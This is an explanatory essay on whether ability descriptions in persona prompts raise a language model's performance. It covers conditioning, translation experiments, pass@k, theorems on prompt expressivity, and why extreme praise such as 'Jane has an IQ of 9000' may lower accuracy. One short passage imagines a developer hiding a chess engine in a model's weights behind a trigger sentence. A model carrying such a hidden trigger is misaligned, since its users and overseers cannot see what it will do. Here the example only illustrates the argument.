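# Can a prompt make a language model simulate an agent more capable than the model itself?

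## How a described character shapes what a model writes

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer system trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Many users begin a request by describing who should answer it, for example by typing "You are a world-class mathematician" before an integral. A prompt that gives the model a role is a persona prompt. The words in it that say how able the character is, without adding any fact or method that would help with the integral, are an ability description. People who write one hope the model will do better mathematics than if it were given only the problem. This hope has some basis in how the models work.

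### Predicting the next token

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, over tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, on the assumption that the whole sequence comes from the same pool of text as the training data. Developers get such a distribution by training a neural network on an enormous body of human writing, repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its prediction errors.

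A program generates text from the model by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability is on "Paris", so the random draw hardly matters. After "The best film ever made is", the probability is spread over many tokens, so two runs of the same prompt can differ from the first word.

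Predicting text well takes more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue that page reliably, a model needs a working method for long multiplication.

Training scores each prediction against the text that came next in the source, whether or not that text is right. If a student on a forum makes a mistake in an integral, the correct prediction includes the mistake. A perfect predictor of forum posts would therefore give wrong answers about as often as the people on the forum do.

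### The prompt as evidence

A prompt works like the opening of a document of unknown origin. Everything in it (spelling, layout, vocabulary, any stated author) is evidence about what kind of document it is, and so about what follows. The model narrows its predictions to text that would plausibly follow the prompt, which is called conditioning. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) warn against imagining that one particular person is responding, because the probabilities cover the ways any person could continue the prompt.

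A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a description could change a model's accuracy. Suppose a certain maths problem appears many times on the internet, each time with an answer underneath. Mathematicians wrote 10% of the answers, and 95% of theirs are right. Students wrote the rest, and 40% of theirs are right. A model that has learned these proportions and is given only the problem will answer correctly with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 45.5%.

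The odds change if the prompt includes a line above the problem that introduces the author as a mathematician. If such a line appears above 30% of the answers by real mathematicians and 1% of the answers by students (some of whom falsely claim to be mathematicians), then by Bayes' rule it raises the chance that a mathematician is writing from 10% to 77%, and the chance of a right answer to about 82%. The model hasn't learned any new mathematics. It could already produce the mathematician's answer, but with the plain prompt it did so only one time in ten. Even a line that removed all doubt about the author would raise the chance of a right answer only to 95%.

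The same mechanism can also make a model perform worse, and some of the clearest early evidence of this comes from code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code, wrote worse code after a prompt with subtle bugs than after a clean one. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which covers tasks on which larger models do worse, notes that this gap widened as the models grew, even though the larger ones wrote more correct code overall. It attributes the result to the training data, in which buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code. A larger model may simply be better at producing the code that most plausibly comes next, even when the user wants the best code it can write.

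Models newer than Codex also repeat bugs. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) examines code completion at points where programmers had previously made mistakes, and gives a case in which GPT-3.5 reproduces the original mistake. Existing post-processing methods made the completions more consistent but did little to reduce the share of wrong ones. This is weaker evidence for conditioning than the Codex result, because a model may have memorised the bug and be unable to write correct code there.

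### The model and its characters

Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the model from whoever seems to be writing, using an idea from the pseudonymous writer janus (2022). On this view, the model and its sampling loop together form a simulator, and the speakers and authors who appear in its text are simulated characters, or "simulacra". These characters can have goals and firm opinions, but the simulator has none, and it will simulate a chess champion or a beginner depending on the text it is given.

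The model also doesn't settle on one character at the start. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes/no questions, and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers, but if the user regenerates that last reply, it sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. The chatbot never chose an object, and its answers only narrowed the set of objects consistent with the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues think of characters in the same way, as a range of candidates that each new line of text narrows. They leave open whether anything inside the network corresponds to those candidates.

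This matters for anyone who tries to measure what a model can do, because every test is of a character the model is simulating. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that a model "can" do something if somebody has found a simulated entity that can, and that "cannot" means only that nobody has found one yet. That goes a little far, since some failures plainly come from the model. Marks and colleagues compare the situation to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may believe it too, in which case describing the character as more learned won't correct the error. Shanahan and colleagues give a similar example of a model that names France as the World Cup champions because its training data stops before Argentina won in 2022. Telling the model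 to play a leading football expert would not give it the newer result.

Describing a capable character can help when the model would otherwise simulate a weaker one than it could. Reynolds and McDonell tested this by having GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, translate French sentences into English. One prompt plainly asked for the translation, in the format OpenAI had used in its own tests. Another gave the French phrase followed by "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". A third only put the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches one made by a human.

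| Prompt | Smaller GPT-3 model | Larger GPT-3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, OpenAI's format | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| "Masterful French translator" | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| Bare labels, no example | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Bare labels, one solved example | 18.0 | 27.6 |

The top two rows show a gain of 14 points for the masterful translator prompt on the larger model. A prompt with only two labels and a colon did just as well on that model, though it contains no claim of skill. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from making it obvious that an English translation comes next. On the smaller model, the expert wording scored three points higher than the labels, so the praise may have helped a little.

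I would not lean on the exact size of these gaps.

The experiment covers one task in one language pair. Reynolds and McDonell got a score of 18.7 for the plain request, well below the 22.4 that OpenAI published, probably for the larger size of model. In the bottom row, adding a solved example lowered the score by almost six points, though an example should help. The score fell because the model treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one continuing story, so the example was misleading evidence about what kind of document the model was completing.

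### Base models and post-trained models

GPT-3 in that experiment was a base model, a model trained only to predict text. A base model given a question may answer it, or may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. The models in the products people use today are post-trained, which means they go through a second stage of training. In this stage, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make accurate, helpful replies more likely and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely.

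Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can already simulate. In their example, a base model that has seen good and bad code can write good code but often doesn't, because good code is not always the most probable continuation. Post-training makes good code the usual continuation.

A post-trained model already writes as a competent, well-informed helper before anyone mentions expertise, so a persona prompt has less to add. If mathematicians write nine in ten of the answers in the toy calculation, instead of one in ten, the model answers the bare problem correctly 89.5% of the time, and the flattering line adds about five percentage points instead of thirty-seven. Successes with persona prompts on GPT-3 are therefore rather weak evidence about current assistants, and conclusions about those assistants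 have to rest on persona experiments with later models.

A post-trained model can still act as a plain text predictor, though. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue formatting. The model continued the line as if it were text inside a programmer's notebook file, adding closing brackets and a software version number, rather than writing a poem.

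Anthropic is confident that the character view captures an important part of how today's assistants behave, but is unsure whether the account is complete and whether it will hold up as post-training gets longer and more intensive. Both doubts matter for prompts that describe a character's abilities, because if post-training builds skills that belong to no character from the training text, naming a character may be a poor way to bring them out.

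### Superhuman, and beyond the model

A character can be superhuman without being more capable than the model writing it. Marks and colleagues recall that neural networks reached superhuman play in chess and Go without learning from any human games. Language models in 2026 beat most people on many written tasks, and no person can match the breadth of what they recall. A character who translates between forty languages is superhuman, but may be well within a model's reach. A character may also have an ordinary human skill that a model lacks. Most schoolchildren can count the R's in "strawberry", and Marks and colleagues list that task among those that models with advanced mathematical skills have gotten wrong.

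According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary cases tends to stop tracking it when people push the measure to extremes or select for it. Restaurants with good reviews are usually better than those with bad ones, but a restaurant with only ecstatic five-star reviews may well have faked them. Praise in a prompt might also stop working when it becomes extreme, because good mathematics is more likely to appear near a phrase like "an experienced mathematician" than near "Jane has an IQ of 9000."

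Can a prompt make a language model simulate an agent more capable than the model itself? If not, when does describing a capable character still get better work than a plain request, and how grand can the description get before the work gets worse?

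## What "more capable than the model" can mean

Whether a simulated character can be more capable than the model depends on what the character is compared with. It can't exceed the model's abilities, because the model produces everything the character writes. But a better-worded request often gets a better answer, so the character can be more capable than the same model is with a worse-worded prompt.

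### Four yardsticks

The simplest comparison is with the model's default performance, its score when the prompt only states the task. In the earlier calculation with mathematicians and students, that score was 45.5%, and adding the line about the author raised it to about 82%. By this measure, the character unsurprisingly did better than the model.

Default performance depends on how the experimenter words the plain task, though. Reynolds and McDonell's translation test showed that if the wording is clumsy, an experimenter may credit a persona prompt with a gain that tidier formatting would also have given.

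A stricter measure of the model's capability is its best prompted performance, the highest score it reaches over all prompts that add no task information, with computation and tools held fixed. In the toy calculation this is 95%, the accuracy of the mathematicians' answers. A prompt that describes a genius is one of the prompts being compared, so it can equal the best score but not exceed it. By this measure, the answer to the opening question is no by definition.

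A story can still describe a character as cleverer than its author. A novelist can spend a month devising a puzzle and have the detective solve it in a minute. But if a reader sends in a new puzzle for the detective, the novelist has to solve it. Likewise, an integral in a prompt is a new puzzle that the model has to solve, however clever the character it is simulating.

Nobody knows a model's best prompted performance for certain. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length makes a given transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, produce the wanted answers is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This is a worst-case result, and people often find good prompts by trial and error. But the best prompt found so far only gives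 a lower bound on the model's best performance. If a new persona prompt beats that record, people have learned something about the model, but the model hasn't changed.

Latent capability is broader. It includes anything that prompting, sampling or light further training can get a model to do, as long as the training does not itself teach the task. Some models have abilities that ordinary prompts miss but a little training recovers. No prompt can exceed latent capability either, because anything a prompt can elicit is part of it by definition. The open question is how much of the gap between default performance and latent capability an ability description can close.

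The last standard of comparison is the ability of the people who wrote the training text. A system trained to imitate people can surpass them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They prove that low-temperature sampling, which makes the most likely moves even more likely, can have this effect. Roughly, players make different mistakes but often agree on the good moves, so favouring the common move filters out many individual mistakes.

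*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill denoising. It also describes two other ways a model can surpass its sources, by drawing on the right expert for each question and by generalizing beyond what any one expert knows. None of these makes a model more capable than itself. The chess model's skill came from its training and sampling settings, and it did not need to be told that it was a champion.

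### How often a model must succeed

Because models sample their answers, the same prompt can give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k .$$

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the pass@k measure to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts (pass@10) and about an 87% chance in 100 attempts (pass@100). *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) calls pass@k "coverage" and treats it as the primary measure of a model's reasoning capacity.

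A model that answers a problem correctly in 2% of its attempts has a pass@100 of 87%, which means that a hundred attempts have an 87% chance of including a right answer. The user still needs a way to find it. Running tests may be enough for a computer program, and a proof checker will do for a formal proof. Where no such check exists, people often take a majority vote, but a hundred attempts will contain only about two right answers, so the vote will produce a wrong answer if the model repeats one more often than that.

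*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats finding a good answer and recognising it as separate resources, and extra samples supply only the first. The gap between them can be large. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that going from 8 attempts to 16 on a hard set of problems raised the share with at least one right answer from 60.3% to 68.9%. A method that used a trained checker to choose one answer failed to pick out the additional right answers, scoring 37.9% with 8 attempts and 38.0% with 16.

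A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Someone who answers a true-or-false question by tossing a coin has a pass@10 of 99.9%.

Two models with the same average score can also differ in how many problems they can solve at all. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test, while another always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 2% on single attempts. With a hundred attempts per problem, the first solves 87% of the problems at least once, while the second still solves 2%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting scores for several values of $k$, the number of attempts per problem, because further training can raise a model's single-attempt score while lowering its score over many attempts.

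*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes measuring consistency as the share of problems on which a model's success rate per attempt is at least some threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the first of those two models scores 0% and the second scores 2%. Based on this measure, we could say that a model solves a problem "reliably" if a high, stated share of its individual attempts, such as 90%, succeed without anyone sorting the right answers from the wrong ones.

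Simulating an able agent requires this kind of reliability. A character who finds the grandmaster's move one time in fifty doesn't play like a grandmaster. If describing an able agent in the prompt raised a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 90%, that would be a large improvement over its default performance, even if the model could already have found the answer with a hundred samples and a checker. It would also be unfair to compare the result of a hundred samples with a single answer from a persona prompt, because the samples take about a hundred times as much computation.

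### Describing ability and supplying it

Suppose a user wants the integral of $x\cos(x^2)$. The prompt "You are a world-class mathematician" describes an ability, while "Substitute $u = x^2$" supplies a method. The user could also supply a relevant formula, three similar solved integrals, space to write out the working, or access to an algebra program. Any of these aids might improve the answer, but the improvement would not show that describing a better mathematician makes the model better at mathematics.

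One rough test is to imagine giving the same words to a willing student who is stuck on the integral. The hint about the substitution helps her, but telling her that she is a world-class mathematician doesn't tell her anything about how to solve it. If telling a language model the same thing helps, it must do so by changing how the model uses the knowledge and skills it already has.

Some prompts are harder to classify.

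A prompt can contain the answer, as in "You are a mathematician who has just worked out that the integral is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sin(x^2)$." This has the form of a persona prompt and will work very well, but whoever wrote it had already worked out the integral.

A prompt can also contain a program, such as a page of instructions for multiplying two forty-digit numbers digit by digit, with a rule for every carry. The prompt doesn't contain the product, and its writer may never have computed it. A model that follows the instructions has to compute the product itself, and may do far better than it does by default. But the method came from the prompt, so this too is supply. The model has shown that it can follow a long procedure accurately, which is useful but different from knowing how to multiply.

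"Think step by step" is the most awkward case, because it contains no facts about the problem and no method specific to it. It gives the model room to reason. The model runs once for every token it writes, so an answer that comes after 300 tokens of working follows 300 more runs than an immediate answer would, and each run can use the tokens from earlier ones.

That extra room can determine whether a task is possible. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Ask, and it shall be given* that earlier work had shown that transformers without intermediate steps can't compute parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Best prompted performance holds computation fixed, so a fair test of "think step by step" against a plain request would give both the same amount of room.

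An ability description can also lead the model to do more computation, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. A model told to be a meticulous professor may write two pages instead of two lines, and the improvement may come from the extra length. An experiment on persona prompts that doesn't account for answer length can't show whether the persona or the length improved the answers. A persona can also include a method. For example, "a mathematician who always differentiates her result to check it" describes a useful way to check an integral. To find out whether the description of ability matters, an experimenter would have to remove it and keep the advice.

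### What prompts can do in principle

Several groups have proved theorems about how far a prompt can change the behaviour of a transformer whose weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed. Some show that the right prompt can make a transformer compute practically anything, and others show that no prompt can make it do certain tasks. The results differ mostly because the groups made different assumptions about the transformer and about what counts as a prompt.

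In one of the strongest results on what prompts can do, Qiu and colleagues construct a single transformer that can compute any computable function, given a suitable prompt. The prompt encodes a program for a two-tape machine as a list of simple instructions, such as "move left", "write a 1" or "jump to another instruction if this cell holds a 0". The transformer runs the program by logging each step, and works out what is on the tapes by looking back through the log. The scheme uses an alphabet of 23 tokens.

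The prompt is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs, so it can't just list the answers. If the prompt contained a chess engine's code, this transformer would play chess as well as the engine, even though the transformer itself contains no information about chess. So a prompt can make a model act as an agent far more capable than the model is by default. But the chess skill comes from the program, which the prompt's author had to supply.

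The theorem also assumes a very unusual transformer, whose weights Qiu and colleagues designed by hand. It computes with exact arithmetic, uses a simplified form of attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the network draws on), and can write as many steps as the program needs. Nobody has shown that training on human text produces a network like this.

Other results concern soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into the network in place of words. Most soft prompts correspond to no text, so a user generally can't type one. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that a soft prompt can make even a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights approximate any function from a broad class of fairly smooth functions. The prompt encodes sample points and the function's values at them. Given a new input,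 the network returns an average of the stored values, weighted toward nearby points. A longer prompt gives a closer approximation. A random network has no skills to draw out, so everything specific to the function comes from the prompt.

The results are less favorable for networks that have already learned something else. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) studies prefixes, an extended kind of soft prompt that inserts numbers at every layer of the network. Many prefixes have no typed equivalent, but every typed prompt has an equivalent prefix, so any limit on prefixes also applies to typed prompts.

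In attention, each position in the text divides its attention among the positions it can draw on. Write $A_{ij}$ for the share that position $i$ gives to position $j$ without a prefix, and $A'_{i0}$ for the share that a one-vector prefix takes. With the prefix in place, the share going to position $j$ becomes

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0}).$$

If "tomato" gives 60% of its attention to "salad" and 40% to "red", and the prefix takes half of the total, those shares fall to 30% and 20%, but their ratio stays the same. Within that layer, a prefix can divert attention to itself and shift the layer's output in a fixed direction, but it can't make "tomato" attend to "red" more than to "salad".

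Petrov and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on simple tasks with lists of digits, then optimising a prefix for one task at a time. Some of these tasks had been in the original training and others were new.

| Tasks in the original training | Task for the prefix | Accuracy before | Accuracy with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort upwards | Sort downwards | 0% | 0% |
| Sort upwards, sort downwards, add 1, add 2 | Sort downwards | 25% | 90% |
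| The same four | Sort upwards, then add 1 | 0% | 93% |
| The same four | Replace each digit by how often it occurs | 0% | 1% |

The second row closely resembles the case of the mathematicians and students. The model could already do all four tasks, but it picked one at random when nothing indicated which the user wanted. The prefix specified the task. In the third row, the prefix combined two skills into a task that the model had not been trained on. But a prefix couldn't create the skill of counting, or make a model trained only to sort in ascending order sort in descending order. Further training of the weights could do both, reaching 85% on descending sorting and 92% on the counting task. For the counting task, this training adjusted no more parameters than a prefix that scored 0%.

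These were toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large ones. The first version of their paper, from October 2023, claimed that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", but the published version says only that they "may not be able to". The formula covers a single layer, and Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix can alter attention in the next layer, though less flexibly than retraining can. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes change attention in language models significantly but still perform badly. That casts more doubt on the proposed explanation for why prefixes struggle than on the finding that they do.

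General theorems don't settle the question for deeper networks, because the answer depends on the weights. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a later proof that prefixes can make a suitable transformer approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another. It leaves open the discrete case, which includes typed text. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) restates a theorem that limits what prompts can do in one-layer transformers whose weights meet certain conditions. For any such transformer, there are two question-and-answer pairs for which no single prompt, however long, can make it answer both questions correctly.

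*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar boundary from Bayes' rule. It considers an ideal predictor trained on many tasks, which infers the current task from the text so far. If the target task was among those in training, some sequence of ordinary tokens will bring the predictor's probability for that task close to 1, and the predictor will then perform as well as possible. If the target requires behaviour unlike anything in training, there may be no such prompt.

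Genewein and colleagues demonstrate this with coin flips. A tuned soft prompt adapted networks trained on coins of every possible bias very well to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No prompt made the networks predict optimally when the coin was equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%. The networks had learned to narrow their estimate to a single bias. A prompt could change which bias they settled on but couldn't make them consider exactly two, whereas retraining the weights could. Genewein and colleagues caution that real language models only approximate the ideal predictor, and that at the scale of these models it is hard to say which tasks are truly new.

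The work by Yu and colleagues is the closest to what users do, because it deals with typed prompts and fixed weights. They argue that there are far fewer short prompts than long answers, so for any transformer there are some long answers that no short prompt can produce. They also prove that a prompt's effect on the average prediction error per token approaches zero as the answer grows much longer than the prompt. When the prompt is extremely long, the network starts to give the same answer to different questions of the same length, because the prompt influences the output far more than the question does.

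The theorem doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues, who could design their transformer around the programs it would run. It also allows a one-line persona to affect a long answer, because it limits the average change per token, and small changes add up. Raising the average log-probability per token by 0.01 (natural log) over a thousand tokens makes the whole answer about 22,000 times as probable.

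### Why these proofs don't help with praise

The proofs that some prompt works depend on what the prompt contains. In the construction by Qiu and colleagues, it contains a program. In Hsu and Lai's, it contains samples of the function. For Genewein and colleagues' coins, it could contain worked examples in the form of a long run of flips, one in five of which is heads. Petrov and colleagues also build transformers that a soft prompt controls completely, and they note that this prompt is a lookup table of the answers. Each of these prompts would have to change if the task changed from sorting to chess. "Jane has an IQ of 9000" could stay the same because it contains no information about either task, so these proofs don't show that it would work.

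A developer could hide a chess engine in a transformer's weights and train the network to use it only when the prompt contains the sentence about Jane. The sentence would then turn a very weak player into a superb one. But the engine would already have been part of the model's latent capability, and the developer could have chosen any other phrase as the trigger.

The amount of information in a description also limits what it can add. Choosing one phrase from a list of a thousand ability descriptions conveys at most about ten bits, or ten yes-or-no answers. That may be enough to pick out one kind of author from the many a model can already imitate, but it is far too little to specify a chess engine.

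## Why extreme praise of a character can lower the quality of its answers

If an ability description works by picking out one kind of author, a badly chosen description can pick out the wrong kind. Cleo Nardo argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, that extreme praise does this. Most of the post is about a different claim, that training a chatbot to have a good quality makes the opposite quality easier to bring out. The argument about praise appears near the beginning and doesn't depend on that claim.

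### Alice and Jane

Nardo first considers prompts that contain only a question. Even a perfect predictor of internet text would answer some of these questions incorrectly, because it would repeat people's mistakes and jokes. For example, it would answer "What's brown and sticky?" with "a stick".

A user can get around the problem by describing a character who doesn't answer that way. In Nardo's example, Alice is sitting in the Bodleian Library in Oxford on 1 March 2023. She is smart, honest and helpful, can instantly look things up in an online encyclopaedia, and never repeats misconceptions, myths or jokes. Bob asks her for the capital of France, and the model writes her reply. Nardo says such prompts normally work better than the question alone. Part of the improvement probably comes from ruling out jokes and myths, which specifies the kind of answer Bob wants rather than how clever Alice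 is.

Other users went much further. Nardo had seen prompts in the style of "Jane has 9000 IQ", which also gave Jane a computer of unlimited power, perfect honesty and boundless benevolence. Nardo expects Jane to give worse answers than Alice, for these reasons:

1. Praise raises accuracy only if, in the training text, characters who receive that praise are more likely to answer correctly.
2. A text that credits someone with an IQ of 9000 is probably fiction.
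3. Fictional geniuses often make stupid mistakes, especially when the plot needs one.
4. So a model that predicts text well will have Jane make more mistakes than Alice.

The claim about praise and accuracy in the training text is close to a definition of a perfect predictor. The claim about fiction is also hard to dispute. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so Jane's IQ would be 593 standard deviations above average. Alice's description is also flattering, but somebody could have written it sincerely, because it would fit a good librarian with a laptop.

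The argument depends mainly on a claim about fictional geniuses. Nardo quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about both AI and fiction, on how mainstream stories portray intelligence. A writer can say that a character speaks a dozen languages, have him beat a supposed grandmaster at chess, and perhaps let him invent a gadget and talk technobabble, all without being clever. Nardo calls such a character "Hollywood-smart" and predicts that Jane is more likely than Alice to have invented a gadget but less likely to recite a correct blueprint for one.

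The harm from extreme praise depends on the question. The genius in a bad thriller still knows that Paris is the capital of France, because the author knows it and the plot doesn't depend on it. If the genius has to solve an integral that takes a page of working, the author will probably skip the working or make it up. If this argument is right, extreme praise should do the most harm on problems that need a lot of working, which are also the problems where people are most tempted to ask for a genius.

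This explanation also predicts that the harm will grow as base models improve. A better predictor is more likely to recognise bad fiction from one line, and will continue it more accurately, including its mistakes. Similarly, buggy prompts hurt larger Codex models more than smaller ones.

Nardo's post includes no test in which Alice and Jane answer the same questions. It discusses GPT-4 throughout, which confused one reader because OpenAI hadn't released it yet, and another reader asked for specific, testable predictions. Commenters also found an apparent mistake in the mathematics behind the post's main claim, and Nardo conceded that they might be right. The argument about Jane doesn't use that mathematics, but it remains a hypothesis until someone measures how often models answer correctly as each character.

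### Why vouching for the story doesn't help

A user who suspects that Jane sounds fictional might add a line above her description saying she is real. Nardo's example is an assurance that the story is "super-duper definitely 100% true and factual". If the model treated this line as true, it would also have to treat the description of Jane as true, and she would answer well. But the line comes from the same unknown author as the claim about her IQ, so a reader who doubts one has good reason to doubt the other.

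Nardo explains the problem with a phrase from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who wrote in 1967 that there is no "outside-text". In Nardo's account, outside-text is the part of a book, such as the preface or blurb, that describes the story from outside and that readers treat as reliable. A false statement there is a lie rather than fiction. Derrida claims that no part of a book has this privilege, because the preface is also text that readers have to interpret. Novelists have long known this, and *Robinson Crusoe* opens with a preface in which a supposed editor vouches for the story as fact.

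A base model receives the whole prompt as one string of tokens, and nothing in the string marks an opening assurance that the text is true as more trustworthy than the line after it. The assurance may even lower the quality of the answer, because such assurances don't appear in encyclopaedias but are common in hoaxes and ghost stories.

One commenter on Nardo's post suggested a way to build real outside-text. Developers would reserve a special marker that appears nowhere on the internet and, during training, put it only in front of text they knew to be true. The marker's meaning would then come from this use, since no fiction would have put it in front of false claims. The commenter doubted, though, that the marker would keep its meaning on questions whose answers the developers couldn't check. The training examples would fit both "true" and "what careful people believe", so a model might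 learn either meaning. Another reader expected the model to treat the marker much like any other claim to be truthful, and so to discount it in a suspicious enough story.

Somebody else asked whether leaving fiction out of the training data would solve the problem, but nobody who replied had tried it. It would remove the novels, but a forum post that mentions an IQ of 9000 is probably a joke, so Jane's description would still resemble text that is a poor source of correct answers.

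### The calculation with invented numbers

Nardo describes a model's prediction as a weighted average over all the processes that could have produced the prompt. In slightly simplified notation,

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) \;\propto\; \sum_X P(X)\,P(\text{prompt} \mid X)\,P(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}, X),$$

where each $X$ is one such process, for example a mathematician answering on a forum or a novelist writing a scene. The weight of a process depends on how common it is and on how likely it was to produce the prompt.

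An example with two kinds of text and invented numbers shows how increasing praise could first raise accuracy and then lower it. Suppose that 70% of the texts containing a certain maths problem are sincere and 30% are fiction. In the fiction, characters solve the problem half the time, whatever their stated IQ. In the sincere texts, accuracy rises with the stated IQ and then levels off. The second column of the table compares how likely a sincere text and a work of fiction are to state each IQ.

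| Stated IQ | Likelihood, sincere : fiction | Chance the text is sincere | Accuracy if sincere | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 : 1 | 70% | 60% | 57% |
| 130 | 1 : 1 | 70% | 80% | 71% |
| 160 | 1 : 4 | 37% | 88% | 64% |
| 9000 | 1 : 1000 | 0.2% | 88% | 50% |

The row for an IQ of 160 starts with odds of 70 to 30 that the text is sincere rather than fiction. Fiction is four times as likely as sincere text to mention such an IQ, so the odds become 70 to 120, which is a 37% chance that the text is sincere. Expected accuracy is then 0.37 × 88% + 0.63 × 50%, or about 64%.

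Raising the stated IQ from 100 to 130 adds 14 points, because the description picks out better mathematicians without making fiction any more likely. Raising it further to 160 picks out even better mathematicians but loses seven points overall. At 9000, the text is almost certainly fiction, and Jane does worse than a character with an average IQ.

In this example, stating an IQ of 160 produces worse answers than stating 130 once fiction is about 1.9 times as likely as sincere text to state an IQ of 160. So a description can backfire without being absurd, as long as it is somewhat more likely to appear in fiction than in sincere text.

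Extreme praise lowers accuracy in this example only because the fictional characters are bad at the problem. If they solved it 90% of the time instead of 50%, expected accuracy would be 83% for an IQ of 130 and 90% for an IQ of 9000, so the extreme praise would help.

By the same numbers, assuring the model that Jane is real would probably raise her accuracy very little. If the words "this is a true story" were ten times as common in sincere text as in fiction, which seems generous, they would raise it from 50% to 51%. They would have to be about 530 times as common in sincere text to raise it to 71%, the accuracy of the character with an IQ of 130.

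### How the label stops tracking the skill

In the table, a stated IQ tracks accuracy over the ordinary range but stops tracking it above that range, as Goodhart's law would suggest. The researcher Scott Garrabrant divided such failures into four types, two of which, regressional and extremal, describe different parts of the table.

In a regressional failure, the measure is partly noise, so selecting for a high value also selects for noise. Some people described as having an IQ of 160 really have one, but others got lucky on a test or had a parent who exaggerated, so the group's average ability is lower than the number suggests. This may partly explain why sincere accuracy rises by 20 points between stated IQs of 100 and 130 but by only eight between 130 and 160. If noise were the only problem, extra praise would help less than expected but do no harm, and the user would still do best to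 pick the highest number available.

In an extremal failure, very high values of the measure occur only in unusual circumstances, where the usual relationship no longer holds. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Recruiting ever taller players would therefore help a team only up to a point. An IQ of 9000, which is in the part of the table where accuracy falls, is a similar extreme. It occurs almost only in fiction and jokes, where the stated number has little to do with whether the answers are right.

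Garrabrant's other two types also have counterparts in prompting. A causal failure happens when someone raises the measure without raising what it measures, like a coach who puts his players in high heels. In ordinary writing, people call a woman a brilliant mathematician mostly because she is one, but a user writes it in a prompt because he wants a good answer. A base model that treats the prompt as a found document would not distinguish these cases. Newer models may, because the web now contains many such prompts followed by a chatbot's answer, and a model trained on them could learn that the words are weak evidence of ability when a user types them. An adversarial failure happens when other people exploit the measure, like the students in the first example who falsely claimed to be mathematicians.

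*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional type doesn't resemble what Goodhart's original law was about, and that any natural definition that includes it is very broad. That seems right for praise. The original law concerned regularities that collapse under pressure, but the sincere regularity only weakens between 130 and 160. Users need a warning about Jane only because of the extremal failure.

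### A ceiling on what a description can do

So far the argument has been about which authors a description picks out. A simple inequality limits the effect of any description, good or bad, on an ideal predictor. Write $q$ for the question, $d$ for the description and $a$ for a particular answer. Then

$$P(a \mid q, d) \;=\; \frac{P(a, d \mid q)}{P(d \mid q)} \;\le\; \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(d \mid q)} .$$

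The equality is the definition of conditional probability. The inequality holds because texts that contain both the description and the answer can't outnumber the texts that contain the answer.

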